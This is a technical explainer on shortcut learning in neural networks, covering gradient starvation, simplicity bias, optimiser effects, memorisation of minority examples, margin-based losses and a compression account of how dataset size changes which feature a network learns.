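A "feature" in this theorem is a statistical pattern in the network's gradients, which may not match anything a person would name, such as a background or a shape. The strong and weak features of the two-weight model always occur together in the same proportion, so the factorisation would treat them as a single feature. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a shortcut that always agrees with the core feature, even though the arithmetic above shows the same kind of crowding out in that case. The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and Morwani and colleagues say that its conditions are hard to interpret.

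Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the effect with a network of 500 hidden units trained to separate two crescents of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. After the researchers moved the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to some of the points. Training for longer didn't restore the curve, and neither did weight decay, dropout (which switches off random units during training), batch normalisation (which rescales the units' values), a different architecture or a different optimiser.

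They focus on cross-entropy and suggest that networks trained with squared error may be more robust because they suffer less from gradient starvation. The two-weight model gives some reason to doubt this. With a squared loss of (1 − m)², the weights still grow in the ratio three to one, and training stops at a margin of 1, with the strong feature contributing 0.9 and the weak one 0.1. Reversing the strong feature still produces a wrong answer. Squared error might help when features are less tightly correlated, which is the case their theory describes.

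Gradient starvation can also be useful, because neglecting weaker features may protect a network from overfitting if the strongest feature remains predictive once the network is deployed. The researchers borrow a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can reach zero loss by following the arrows, after which it can learn nothing more about chess from the book. They think the problem is that the network stops before it also learns chess, and see no harm in its learning the arrows.

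### Simplicity bias

Even when two features have the same scale, a network may learn one more slowly because it requires a more complicated function. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to use simple features and neglect complex ones that are equally or more predictive. Shah and colleagues defined a feature's complexity as the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as possible from that feature alone.

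Each input in the synthetic data has 50 coordinates. One is a linear feature, for which negative examples lie between −1 and −0.1 and positive examples between 0.1 and 1, so a single threshold separates them. The others are "slab" features, for which the two classes occupy alternating intervals, so a feature with five slabs needs four thresholds. Any one coordinate is enough to determine the label, and the researchers rotate the data so that no feature lines up with a single input to the network.

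Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied exclusively on the linear feature. Shuffling it among the test examples left the networks unable to tell the classes apart. After all 49 slab features were shuffled together, the networks still ranked every positive example above every negative one, and the distribution of scores from a network with 100 hidden units hardly changed. A network with 2,000 hidden units behaved the same way on data with one linear feature and 249 slab features. The networks were able to learn slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy when trained on the same number of examples without the linear feature.

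Shah and colleagues also prove that this happens in a small network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The inputs contain one linear feature with values −1 and +1, one three-slab feature with values −1, 0 and +1, and many coordinates of random noise. The network trains with the hinge loss, which is max(0, 1 − m) for margin m, so the loss is zero once the margin reaches 1. After a few steps of gradient descent, the weights on the linear feature are larger than those on the slab feature by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs. The slab weights have barely moved from their random starting values, yet the network makes almost no errors on new data.

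In the first gradient step, every example pushes the weight on the linear feature in the same direction. On the slab feature, one class lies at 0 and the other is split evenly between −1 and +1, so the pushes from the two ends nearly cancel. To use the slab feature, the network has to develop some units that respond to −1 and others that respond to +1, but the linear feature brings the loss close to zero before this can happen.

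### Digits stacked on vehicles

Shah and colleagues used their images of digits stacked on vehicles to test whether ordinary image networks behave in the same way. The dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, combines MNIST digits with CIFAR vehicles and has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. In the shuffling test, MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 all relied completely on the digit. The vehicles are not especially difficult to classify, since GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy on them when the digits were absent.

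The researchers also looked for one small, fixed change to the pixels that would make DenseNet-121 misclassify many images at once. Of the change they found, 99.3% was in the half of the image with the digit. This suggests a link between simplicity bias and the fragility of networks. A classifier that depends on a single feature can be fooled by a small change to it, whereas one that combined many features would change its answer only if most of them changed.

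The digit in these images predicts the label perfectly. In another synthetic dataset, the researchers made the linear feature uninformative for 10% of the examples, which limited it to 95% accuracy, and left the seven-slab features perfectly predictive. They trained fully connected networks of six sizes and searched over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. The networks still used only the linear feature, as shuffling it reduced test accuracy to chance. They scored between 98% and nearly 100% on the training data but only 94% to 95% on new data, presumably because they had memorised most of the training examples for which the linear feature was uninformative.

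Common remedies such as dropout and weight decay did not make the networks use the complex slab features, and neither did changing the activation function. Averaging the outputs of independently trained networks helped somewhat when the simple features were noisy, but the combined classifier still did not use the complex ones. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause errors, increased the margin by making the network combine several simple features, but it also left the complex features unused.

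These experiments are better evidence of what can happen than of what usually happens. The constructed features are far cleaner than most features of photographs, and on Waterbirds, ordinary networks partly use the bird as well as the background. Shah and colleagues also say that some variant of gradient descent might still work, although the search over training settings didn't find one.

### A broader result for one hidden layer

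Morwani and colleagues extended the theory beyond slabs to a family of datasets they call the independent features model. Given the label, the coordinates are independent of one another, and each can have almost any distribution. Exactly one coordinate must be linearly separable, and at least one other must be enough to determine the label through a nonlinear boundary.

One definition of simplicity bias in a network with one hidden layer is dependence on only a few directions in the input space. The test for it combines two inputs, taking the part along those directions from the first and everything else from the second. If the network has the bias, its output stays almost the same as for the first input, even though a second network could classify accurately using only the part of the first input that was replaced. This resembles the shuffling test but doesn't require naming the features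 in advance.

They prove that, in the limit of infinite width, the trained network depends only on the linearly separable coordinate, no matter how many others could also determine the label. The hidden units form two groups that weight this coordinate with opposite signs. This result holds in the rich regime, where the starting weights are such that training substantially changes what the hidden units respond to. The theorem of Pezeshki and colleagues applies to the lazy regime, where the weights stay close to their starting values. The rich regime describes most practical networks better, so the result suggests that the bias isn't just an artefact of the linear approximation.

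The theorem assumes that training converges and that the two classes lie on opposite sides of zero on the linear coordinate, each at least one unit away. The complex coordinates need only separate the classes by one unit in total. The simple feature is therefore also a large one, so the result doesn't separate the effect of simplicity from that of scale. Shah and colleagues' theorem covers a narrower range of data but holds even when the gap between classes is much smaller on the linear feature than on the complex ones. Morwani and colleagues also report that networks with one hidden layer depend on few directions when trained on Waterbirds and on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. Their theory does not extend to deeper networks.

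### Gradient descent and Adam

All of these theorems concern plain gradient descent or its stochastic version (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Many networks, including most language models, train with Adam or one of its variants. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient g, along with a running average of its square:

gradient descent: w ← w − η g

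Adam: w ← w − η × (average of recent g) / √(average of recent g²)

The division makes the step size similar for all weights, whether their gradients are large or small. If the averages cover only the current step, the fraction is +1 or −1, and the method is called sign descent.

In the two-weight model, the gradient for w₁ is always three times the gradient for w₂. Adam divides out that factor, so both weights grow at the same rate.

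| Method | w₁ | w₂ | Contribution of strong feature | Contribution of weak feature | Margin if the strong feature is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | −4 |
| Sign descent or Adam | 1.25 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 1.25 | −2.5 |

At a total margin of 5, switching from gradient descent to Adam raises the weak feature's share from 10% to 25%, because a feature's contribution is proportional to the square of its scale with gradient descent and to the scale itself with Adam. Adam reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it, and the model still misclassifies the reversed example.

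*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies the same difference in networks with a hidden layer. Its synthetic data has one cluster of negative examples on the left of a plane and two clusters of positive examples on the right, one above the other. The horizontal coordinate is a simple feature that nearly separates the classes. The vertical coordinate resembles a three-slab feature, because the positive examples lie above and below the negative ones. The best boundary bends to use both coordinates.

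Gradient descent with very small steps provably turns every hidden unit towards the horizontal axis, which produces a straight boundary that ignores the vertical coordinate. With sign descent, the units that push the output towards the positive class turn diagonally upwards or downwards, depending on where they started, and the boundary bends. This happens because the vertical part of the gradient is small but not zero, and sign descent makes the vertical step as large as the horizontal one. For suitable cluster positions and widths, the bent boundary also provably makes fewer errors on new data.

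Both results about training assume unlimited data and a linear loss, −yf, where f is the network's score. The gradient of this loss with respect to the score doesn't shrink as the margin grows, so the kind of gradient starvation in the two-weight model can't occur. The theorems instead describe how the optimiser divides each step between the coordinates. In practice, both effects probably occur at once.

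To include Adam's running averages, the researchers had to shrink each cluster to a single point, and the methods differ less in that setting. For one choice of cluster positions that their theorem covers (ω = 2), about 15% of hidden units use the vertical coordinate under gradient descent and about 30% under Adam. With finite samples and the usual cross-entropy loss, Adam again learned the more bent boundary, but its test accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points higher.

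### Three tests with a shortcut

The differences between SGD and Adam were larger when Vasudeva and colleagues added a shortcut that failed in testing. In one experiment, a network had to distinguish images of the digit 0 from those of 1 and 2. Each image had a 2-by-2-pixel patch in the corner, red for 0 and green for the others, and the researchers swapped the colours in the test images. A network trained with SGD was 66.6% accurate on the test images, compared with 86% for one trained with Adam. The SGD network's predictions matched those of a purely linear model on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network, which is consistent with SGD having learned the simpler function.

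They also used a version of MNIST-CIFAR in which the digit matches the label 95% of the time and the vehicle always does. Worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-18 was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. When they replaced the digit with a black rectangle, these rose to 1.7% and 20.6%. Both networks therefore usually followed the digit when it conflicted with the vehicle, although a new output layer could extract much more information about the vehicle from either network. When the digit matched the label 99% of the time, Adam's advantage nearly disappeared, and worst-group accuracy was 0.2% with Adam and 0.0% with SGD.

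The remaining test used strings of 50 values, each +1 or −1. The shortcut is a single value that matches the label in 90% of examples. The core feature always matches it but depends on eight values through a "staircase" function, which is +1 when

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x₈ ≥ 0

and −1 otherwise. The other 41 values are irrelevant. At comparable training loss, SGD reached 89.6% test accuracy and Adam 97.9%. The researchers then retrained the output layer to predict the core feature, and the correlation between its predictions and the true values was 0.51 for SGD and 0.87 for Adam.

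The training curves suggest how this difference arose. Both networks learned the shortcut early, but the SGD network kept it while learning part of the core feature, whereas the Adam network largely lost it while learning the core feature. Simplicity bias therefore seems less permanent here than in the slab experiments. Vasudeva and colleagues cite Kalimeris and colleagues (2019), who found that networks trained with SGD first approximate the best linear predictor and only later use more complex features. The staircase function may be easier to learn gradually than slabs because its first term is a single value that partly predicts the label.

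### Whether tuning explains the difference

Vasudeva and colleagues also cite findings that make a general advantage for Adam less likely. Wilson and colleagues (2017) helped establish the common view that SGD generalises better on images. Zou and colleagues (2023) found that convolutional networks could generalise better when trained with gradient descent than with Adam on a dataset modelled on images. Vasudeva and colleagues suggest that SGD may be better on familiar data and Adam better under some shifts, because a richer set of features helps only when the simple ones fail.

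The theory of what happens late in training is also unsettled. For linear models on separable data, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that Adam tends towards the largest-margin solution that limits the largest weight, whereas gradient descent tends towards the one that limits the sum of squared weights. The weights in the two-weight table already have the corresponding ratios. But for a broad class of nonlinear networks, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that sign descent and a close relative of Adam eventually satisfy the same margin conditions as gradient descent. Adam failed to produce a curved boundary in the crescent experiment, and Shah and colleagues found extreme simplicity bias with several optimisers.

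Tuning is another possible explanation, because SGD and Adam need different learning rates and a poor choice can worsen the results of either. In the MNIST-CIFAR experiment, Vasudeva and colleagues used one initial rate for each method, 0.001 for SGD and 0.0001 for Adam. The SGD rate was a hundredth of the one they used in the experiment with coloured patches. That experiment used a different network, so the comparison doesn't show that the lower rate was wrong. But without a search over learning rates, it is hard to know how much of the 13-point difference comes from the optimiser.

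The experiment with strings is better evidence because the researchers tried a range of learning rates for both methods and kept the best. Adam still scored higher, but by how much depended on the starting weights. With three other ways of setting them, SGD scored 95% to 96% at comparable training loss, and the difference shrank from about eight points to between two and three. By the end of training, the difference had grown to at least three points in every case. Tuning the learning rate therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, though much of the eight-point difference came from starting weights that suited SGD badly.

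On the standard benchmarks Waterbirds and CelebA, Adam's worst-group accuracy was slightly higher than SGD's, but the differences were smaller than the variation between Adam's own runs. Adam scored 73.4% on Waterbirds, against 72.0% for SGD, and 68.2% against 67.6% on CelebA, where networks classify the hair colour of celebrities and gender is the shortcut. The researchers also tried four combinations of settings for Adam on these datasets, but took the SGD settings from earlier work.

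The differences were much larger for language. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments that networks classify as toxic or not, worst-group accuracy was 69.6% with Adam and 43.7% with SGD. But SGD was also 11 points worse on average, so it may have trained badly. MultiNLI, where networks classify whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, is more informative because average accuracy differed by less than two points while worst-group accuracy differed by 13. However, the researchers tried only one learning rate for SGD.

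Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that gradient descent on the full dataset favours shortcuts, while SGD with small batches favours core features. They model training examples as players in a game. Each example's gradient can strengthen a part of the network that detects either the shortcut or the core feature, and the payoff is the resulting reduction in loss. Random variation between batches can shift learning away from the shortcut that dominated early in training.

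The proof assumes that the two parts have already formed and don't interact, and it uses squared error, so we can conclude little directly from it about the networks above. But the researchers also trained networks on coloured digits and found that smaller batches reduced shortcut bias. Adding random noise to the images increased the bias, even though the noise contained no information about the label. If the batch size alone can change which feature SGD favours, a comparison with Adam at a single batch size can't establish a general ranking of the two methods. Batch size also mattered in Vasudeva and colleagues' own experiments, where Adam learned a less bent boundary with batches of 50 than with the full dataset.

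## Why rare counterexamples often fail to remove a shortcut

The background suggests the wrong bird in about 240 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images. Researchers call these images minority examples and the other 95% majority examples. The Waterbirds networks that fitted every training image still scored only 60% in the worst group of new images, so they must have fitted many of the minority examples in a way that doesn't work for other birds. This is surprising because minority examples should counteract gradient starvation. A network that relies on the background misclassifies them, so they keep producing large gradients after the majority examples have almost stopped. Those gradients should eventually make the network switch to the bird's shape, which fits all the images.

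### Gradient descent and the largest margin

On separable data, gradient descent tends towards the largest margin for a given size of the weights. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this for linear models that train with the logistic loss. The ratios of the weights approach those of the solution to this problem:

minimise w₁² + w₂² + …, subject to a margin of at least 1 on every training example.

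The sum is the squared norm of the weights. It acts as a penalty, and features with a large scale add little to it because they need only small weights. *Position* (2026) notes that Lyu and Li (2020) extended the result to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant.

Cheapness alone doesn't explain why the shortcut survives. Suppose that the core feature equals the label y (+1 or −1) and that the shortcut equals 3y on majority examples and −3y on minority examples. Let c and s be the amounts that the core feature and the shortcut add to the margin of a majority example. The shortcut counts against the right answer on a minority example, so the two requirements are

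c + s ≥ 1 and c − s ≥ 1.

The smallest-norm solution is c = 1 and s = 0, however large the shortcut's scale. In principle, then, a single minority example is enough to remove the shortcut. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) starts from the same puzzle. Its four-point dataset has one point for each combination of label and shortcut. The dataset seems to contain everything that matters about cows on grass and camels on sand, but the largest-margin classifier ignores the shortcut.

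### The cost of memorising exceptions

Real photographs also contain details that occur in only one image, such as a particular pattern of waves. A network can use these details to correct its answer for that image while hardly changing its answers for others. Researchers call this memorising an example. We can add this to the model by giving each example a private direction of length 10, at right angles to the two features and to every other example's private direction.

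A model that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1, so its squared norm is 1. A model that uses only the shortcut needs a weight of 1/3, which costs 1/9 and gives every majority example a margin of 1. But each minority example then has a margin of −1 and needs another 2 from its private direction. That takes a weight of 0.2, which costs 0.04. With k minority examples, the total is

1/9 + 0.04k,

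which is less than 1 for up to 22 minority examples.

These are two pure strategies, and the true optimum mixes them. If the majority is too large to be worth memorising, the best model has c = 1 − s and memorises whatever the minority examples still lack. Its squared norm is (1 − s)² + s²/9 + 0.04ks², which is smallest when

s = 1 / (1 + 1/9 + 0.04k).

A new minority example has a private direction that the model has never met, so its margin is only c − s.

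| Minority examples (k) | Squared norm, shortcut and memorising only | Squared norm, best mixture | Shortcut's contribution (s) | Margin on a new minority example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.80 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.66 | −0.32 |
| 22 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | about 0 |
| 50 | 2.11 | 0.68 | 0.32 | +0.36 |
| 100 | 4.11 | 0.80 | 0.20 | +0.61 |

With fewer than 22 minority examples, the best mixture fits all of them but misclassifies every new one. This threshold is a number of examples, not a percentage, which is one reason dataset size matters. The threshold also depends on how distinctive each example is. Doubling the length of the private directions to 20 makes memorising four times easier and raises the threshold to 88.

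Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, tested the role of memorising. They trained a model on data in which a shortcut matched the label 90% of the time and was easier to learn than the core feature. When the examples had no noise of their own, the model learned the shortcut first, then moved to the core feature, and correctly classified new examples where the shortcut failed. When they added random noise to each example, the model used the noise to fit the training examples where the shortcut failed, and kept the shortcut. They also proved that both outcomes occur in a linear model in the limit of a large dataset. This is good evidence that, at least in linear models, a shortcut does more damage when the model can also memorise the exceptions.

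Something similar seems to happen in larger networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) finds that a small set of neurons is responsible for fitting the minority examples. These neurons strongly affect accuracy on the minority training examples but barely affect accuracy on the majority.

### Geometric skew

Nagarajan and colleagues found that a network can easily fit the few examples on which the shortcut fails without memorising them, by learning a weak version of the core feature that is good enough for those examples. They passed images of handwritten digits through a layer with random weights, then trained a linear classifier on the output to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The smallest weight norm that gave every image a margin of 1 grew with the number of training images. They don't explain why, but suspect that larger samples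 contain more of the difficult images.

A minority of a few hundred images is therefore much cheaper to classify from the digit than the whole dataset is. The classifier can save norm by using the shortcut for the majority and a cheap digit rule for the minority. Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference in cost a geometric skew. If R is the norm needed to classify the minority from the core feature, divided by the norm needed for the whole dataset, and the shortcut is always +1 or −1, then its weight w_s in the largest-margin classifier satisfies

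1 − 2√R ≤ w_s ≤ 1/R − 1.

In the four-point dataset, the minority is as hard to fit as the full set, so R is 1 and the upper limit on the shortcut's weight is zero. When R is below 1/16, the weight exceeds 0.5, so reversing the shortcut misclassifies an example whose margin was 1. The bounds are loose between these values. When R is 0.5, for example, they allow any weight from below zero up to 1.

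In the digit experiment, the researchers added a two-valued "background colour" and reversed its relation to the label in testing. Accuracy fell steadily as they strengthened the relation in training, as the theory predicts. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but a ResNet trained on small photographs with a coloured line added failed similarly. Its accuracy dropped by at least 10 points when the line's colour no longer matched the class. The researchers attribute this drop to the larger norms required to fit more of the photographs.

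### Statistical skew

Even where the largest-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, gradient descent may take too long to get there. The four-point dataset is simple enough to solve exactly. Take a shortcut with the same scale as the core feature that matches the label 95% of the time, and replace the logistic loss with e^(−m), which behaves similarly for large margins. With very small steps, and t for training time (steps × η), the margins are

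majority examples: ln(1 + 1.9t)

minority examples: ln(1 + 0.1t)

The shortcut's contribution is half the difference between them, and it rises towards ½ ln 19, or about 1.47. It becomes smaller relative to the core feature's contribution only because the core feature's contribution keeps growing, at a logarithmic rate. The shortcut contributes 24% as much as the core feature at t = 1,000 and 11% as much at t = 1,000,000. Training would have to continue to about t = 14 trillion for that figure to fall to 5%.

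Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew. They prove that, for a wider range of linear problems, the ratio falls in proportion to 1/ln t, and more slowly when the shortcut matches the label more often. The early steps cause the problem because all the examples then have gradients of similar size, so the majority contributes most of each update. By the time the minority examples dominate, the gradients are too small to undo the effect quickly.

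In this calculation the minority margin is always positive, so the classifier still gets new minority examples right. It would get them wrong if the shortcut became much stronger after training, a little over four times as strong at t = 1,000. Statistical skew can therefore leave a weakness that an ordinary conflict test misses.

To separate this effect from geometric skew in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of an image set and added a shortcut that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They then duplicated the matching copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Repeating an image doesn't change which classifier has the largest margin, but networks trained on the unbalanced version relied on the shortcut more. This happened with both digits and photographs, in tests that varied the shortcut's strength and how well it matched the label. The number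 of repetitions therefore matters in itself over realistic training times.

### Larger networks

If memorising helps to preserve shortcuts, a network with more capacity to memorise might rely on them more. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) by making models larger than necessary to fit all the training data (overparameterisation). They weighted minority examples more heavily in the loss so that each group counted equally.

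Researchers trained a small residual network on the CelebA hair-colour task at up to 96 times its narrowest width. The narrowest version had a worst-group error, meaning the error rate on the group it classified least accurately, of 12.4% in training and 25.6% in testing. Wide versions made no training errors, but their worst-group test error exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, the researchers trained linear classifiers on random combinations of features from a pretrained network. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, reached with only 90 combinations. Models large enough to fit every training image had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%. On both tasks, average accuracy improved with model size.

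A small model can't memorise the minority examples, so giving them extra weight forces it towards the core feature. A large model can memorise them instead of learning that feature. In a linear model that fits every example, the extra weight doesn't change the final largest-margin solution, which depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights.

The researchers explain large models' reliance on the shortcut with an argument like the one above, except that their core feature is noisy. A model that uses this feature has to memorise a fixed fraction of all training examples, while a model that uses a cleaner shortcut has to memorise only the minority. They prove that the worst-group error of a sufficiently large linear model is then at least two thirds, but the proof requires fewer than one minority example in 2,000. Their simulations show the same pattern with a 10% minority. When the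 groups were equal in size, larger models did better on the worst group.

This doesn't mean larger networks are generally worse. Sagawa and colleagues found that without the extra weight, both small and large models had high worst-group error. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) reports that larger models trained this way did no worse on rare groups in any of its vision and language tests. Larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, perhaps because pretraining had already made the core feature easier to use.

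### Margin-controlling losses

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the preference for large margins causes shortcut learning, even without overparameterisation. They trained a linear model with 300 weights on 1,000 examples. Each input contained a core feature equal to the label, a shortcut feature ten times as large that matched the label 90% of the time, and 298 random noise features. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model fitted every training example. On new data, it was about 90% accurate where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% accurate where it didn't.

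The model had fewer weights than examples, but still enough noise columns to memorise the hundred or so minority examples. Puli and colleagues prove that the largest-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the minority is small, the shortcut is large, and the number of noise columns is a large enough multiple of the number of minority examples. A model can therefore favour the shortcut when it has room to memorise the exceptions, even if it can't memorise the whole dataset. The theorem doesn't specify how large the multiple must be. Because gradient descent approaches the largest margin so slowly, statistical skew could also explain some of the model's reliance on the shortcut in the experiment.

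Their remedy is to train for equal margins instead of large ones. If a classifier relies on a shortcut, its margins tend to be larger on majority examples than on minority ones. A classifier that uses only a perfect core feature can give every example the same margin, and in a linear model with fewer weights than examples it is the only one that can. Puli and colleagues tested four losses that stop rewarding a margin once it is large enough:

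- The damped loss replaces the margin m in the logistic loss with m(1 − σ(m/T)), where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and T sets the scale. The replacement peaks when m is about 1.28T and then falls.
- The stitched loss is the ordinary logistic loss up to a threshold u, after which it replaces m with 2u − m, so the loss rises again.
- The log penalty adds λ ln(1 + f²) to the logistic loss, where f is the network's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty.
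- Spectral decoupling adds λf². Pezeshki and colleagues originally proposed it as a remedy for gradient starvation.

All four did better than standard training in the worst group, including when the researchers chose the training settings without using any information about the groups:

| Loss | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cross-entropy | 69.1% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
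| Damped | 74.8% | 70.8% | 65.6% |
| Stitched | 74.5% | 76.7% | 66.0% |
| Log penalty | 77.9% | 74.2% | 66.8% |
| Spectral decoupling | 78.7% | 70.3% | 67.8% |

These are averages over only two runs. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of standard training also varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay, and reached 72.8% when the researchers used group labels to choose these settings. The researchers suggest that large values of both settings keep margins from growing and so have much the same effect as the new losses.

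The theory only partly explains these results. In the example with private directions, the memorising solution already gives every training example a margin of exactly 1, so requiring equal margins wouldn't rule it out. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that overparameterised models, the kind they used in these experiments, have many equal-margin solutions. Equal margins also can't help if the training data contain no minority examples, because a classifier that uses only the shortcut then has equal margins too. The losses may work in practice because they stop the network from increasing its confidence on majority examples before it has learned much else, but the linear theorem doesn't show this.

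### Shortcut saturation

Counterexamples sometimes do displace a shortcut, and they can do so more often when they are rarer. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to classify the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 as odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even, which matched the correct answer in 50%, 70% or 90% of the 16,384 training lists. The researchers counted a run as successful if, at any checkpoint, the network correctly classified all 2,048 lists in a separate test set, where the shortcut always gave the wrong answer.

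| Network | 50% match | 70% match | 90% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Each figure is the share of 30 runs that succeeded. An attention head is a component that combines information from different positions in the list. At a 50% match the shortcut carries no information about the label, so the failures in that column are failures to learn the sum rule, not cases of shortcut reliance. The comparison between 70% and 90% is more relevant. The two-layer networks learned the rule more often at 90%, with a third as many minority examples.

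In Chou and Hoang's explanation, which they call shortcut saturation, the network soon uses the shortcut to classify the majority examples confidently, and the gradients from those examples almost vanish. The minority examples then supply most of the remaining gradient, which can reorganise a network with enough capacity. A theoretical result in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) fits this account. In the paper's simplified model, margin growth always slows on majority examples, but it speeds up on a minority example if the shortcut's term in the equation outweighs the core feature's.

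The gradient measurements also suggest why one-layer networks get stuck. At a 90% match, a one-layer network with one head ended with gradients 8.8 times as large on minority examples as on majority ones, pointing in almost exactly opposite directions. Since majority examples were nine times as common, the total gradients from the two groups nearly cancelled. At a 70% match, the gradients were 2.4 times as large on minority examples, and majority examples were 2.3 times as common. In two-layer networks with two heads, the average gradient ratio at a 90% match was 16.8, so the minority examples had the larger total gradient. But that average varied widely between runs and was measured at the end of training, when many of the networks had already learned the rule.

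The shortcut may also have helped by teaching the networks part of the task. To use it, a network has to learn which numbers are odd, and it needs the same information to work out whether the sum is odd. The measurements partly support this. When reliance on the largest number peaked, the two-layer networks trained at a 90% match already represented odd and even numbers clearly, while those trained at a 50% match never did. A background of trees teaches a network much less about the shape of a duck, so the benefit may not carry over to Waterbirds.

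Chou and Hoang describe limits to their result. With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs succeeded at a 90% match, but 15 of those later went back to the shortcut. When the numbers ranged from 0 to 10, the same kind of network succeeded in all ten runs, even at a 50% match. When the task was to find the remainder after dividing the sum by three, and the shortcut was the largest number's remainder, a one-layer network had the highest success rate.

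### When to expect each outcome

A network can fail to learn the core feature even when it cannot memorise its training examples. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a network with one hidden layer that receives new random examples at every step. Each example is a string of d values, all +1 or −1. The label depends on the core feature, which is whether the first two values differ. The third value is a shortcut that usually matches the label. The network learns the shortcut exponentially fast, and its large margins on the majority examples, where the shortcut matches the label, then suppress learning of the core feature.

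They prove that if the share of minority examples shrinks faster than 1/ln d as the strings get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even with about as much training as the network would need to learn the core feature alone. If the share stays constant, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature in separate hidden units while keeping the shortcut.

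A shortcut is most likely to survive when a network trains repeatedly on the same few minority examples and can easily memorise them. If the minority examples are new each time, or too numerous to memorise easily, a network that can compute the core feature will probably learn it, given enough time. A network may still keep relying on the shortcut if minority examples make up a tiny share of the data or if it has too little capacity for the core feature.

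Comparing a network's accuracy on the minority examples used in training with its accuracy on new ones can help tell these failures apart. A network that has memorised the minority training examples scores well on them and badly on new ones, as the Waterbirds networks did. If it scores badly on both, it hasn't memorised them, and longer training or a larger network might still help.

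## How the amount of training data changes the preferred feature

If one image in twenty contradicts a shortcut, a dataset ten times as large contains ten times as many of these images, so a network has more to gain from learning the core feature. Marty and colleagues explain this effect in general terms by treating learning as data compression. They argue that a network changes features once it has enough examples to justify a more complicated model. Their account also implies that still more data can make a network give up a robust feature for cues that are more accurate in training but fail elsewhere.

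### Learning as compression

Suppose two people have the same bird photographs, but only one has the labels and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If the two possible labels are equally common, each one takes one bit. She can use fewer bits by first sending a model that predicts labels from photographs. Each label then takes as many bits as the model's cross-entropy loss on it, calculated with base-2 logarithms. If the model is 95% confident, the label takes 0.07 bits when the model is right and 4.3 bits when it is wrong. But sending the model also takes bits, so a complicated model is only worth sending if it saves more bits on the labels than it takes to send.

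Statisticians call the principle of choosing the shortest total message minimum description length. Marty and colleagues propose that a trained network behaves as if it had chosen the model p that minimises

L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of excess bits per label compared with the best possible predictor. (D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and the model's, averaged over the inputs.) The bits that even the best predictor would need are the same for every model, so they don't affect the choice.

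L(p) stays fixed as the dataset grows, while the other term grows in proportion to N. Simple models therefore win on small datasets and accurate ones on large datasets. If model b is more complex than model a but also more accurate, their totals are equal when

N = (L(b) − L(a)) / (D(a) − D(b)).

Suppose that a network could learn any of three models. One uses a shortcut and another uses a robust feature. The last also uses cues specific to an environment, which here means one of the sources the data come from, such as a particular camera. It might recognise the camera from a mark on the image and use the way that camera's backgrounds go with the birds. In this invented example, the totals in bits are:

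| Model | Bits to describe it | Excess bits per label | Total at N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.30 | 400 | 3,100 | 30,100 | 300,100 |
| Robust | 1,000 | 0.02 | 1,020 | 1,200 | 3,000 | 21,000 |
| With environment-specific cues | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The robust model becomes preferable to the shortcut at 900/0.28, or about 3,200 examples. It remains the preferred model until 19,000/0.02, or 950,000 examples, when a model that uses environment-specific cues becomes preferable. Those cues may fail on images from a new camera.

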